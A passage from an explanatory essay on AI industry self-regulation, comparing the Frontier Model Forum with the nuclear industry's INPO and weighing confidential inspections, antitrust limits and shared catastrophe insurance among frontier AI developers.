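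Better ratings and audits can also weaken the incentives that a shared reputation creates. They let customers reward a careful developer, but they protect it from a careless rival's mistakes too, so it has less reason to spend money on making that rival safer. Lenox considers this a reasonable trade-off, because companies that bear the consequences of their own conduct have less need to organize collectively. The trade-off works less well for AI security, which outsiders can hardly judge, and for catastrophes that would hurt everyone however good the ratings were.

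### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The Frontier Model Forum is AI's closest equivalent to these industry bodies. Its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* lists six members, all with published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list, though an accident at one of them could still damage the members' reputations. INPO, by contrast, includes every American nuclear utility.

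The Forum's main contribution is helping companies describe dangers in the same way. It distinguishes abilities that could enable severe harm from the level of risk at which a developer should stop or hold back a release. Common definitions are useful because an inspector can't compare two companies that mean different things by a "critical" model. The Forum also recommends that developers voluntarily share information about risks.

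When developers judge only marginal risk, small increases in danger add up. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and has no answer to it yet. A fixed standard would prevent it but could put careful developers at a disadvantage. INPO's members faced less of this problem because they didn't compete as hard and an outside body judged all of them.

The report describes cooperation between companies, not inspections or penalties. The Forum could presumably expel a member, but an expelled developer could keep selling its models. Stronger penalties might violate antitrust law. In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, written when he chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, Robert Pitofsky warned that companies can use self-regulation to damage rivals they fear they can't beat in the market. He also argued that an overly rigid reading of the law shouldn't block well-intended efforts. If Google, OpenAI and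 Anthropic punished a smaller developer for failing an inspection, a court would have to decide whether they were damaging a rival or making a well-intended effort at self-regulation.

### Borrowing from INPO

Confidential reports like INPO's would suit the practices that competition spreads least well. A developer could show an inspector how it protects its model weights without publishing anything that would help thieves. The inspector would share the developer's rating with the other companies' chief executives, an insurer and a regulator, so a poor rating would have consequences even if customers never saw it.

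The inspectors probably couldn't come from rival companies, though they often do at INPO. Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep information from other developers, so it is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers into its offices. Independent evaluators avoid that problem, but their findings put less pressure on a chief executive if rivals never learn of them.

Shared insurance could strengthen the incentive. Suppose a law required each of five developers to pay $10 billion if any of them caused a catastrophe. If each had a 2% chance of causing one in a given year, a developer could expect to pay an average of about $800 million a year for catastrophes caused by its four rivals. Inspections that halved the rivals' risks would save it about $400 million a year, even if customers could tell the companies apart perfectly. In the adoption rule, h would then include harm from rivals' accidents as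 well as the developer's own. The arrangement would work badly if some developers couldn't pay, or if the catastrophe did far more than $50 billion of damage.

None of this would replace a regulator. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted the oil and gas industry to create a body like INPO. Greg Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British rail industry, stresses that the commission intended it to supplement government regulation. AI developers currently face fines under state law but can decline a federal review process. The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 concerned who could use them, not how Anthropic ran its laboratory.

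INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal program for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026, although Oklo, which has Altman's support, hoped to join. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that such companies question anything that doesn't directly contribute to profit. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce its inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch would have both weaknesses from the start, with no government oversight and no power over developers that chose not to join.
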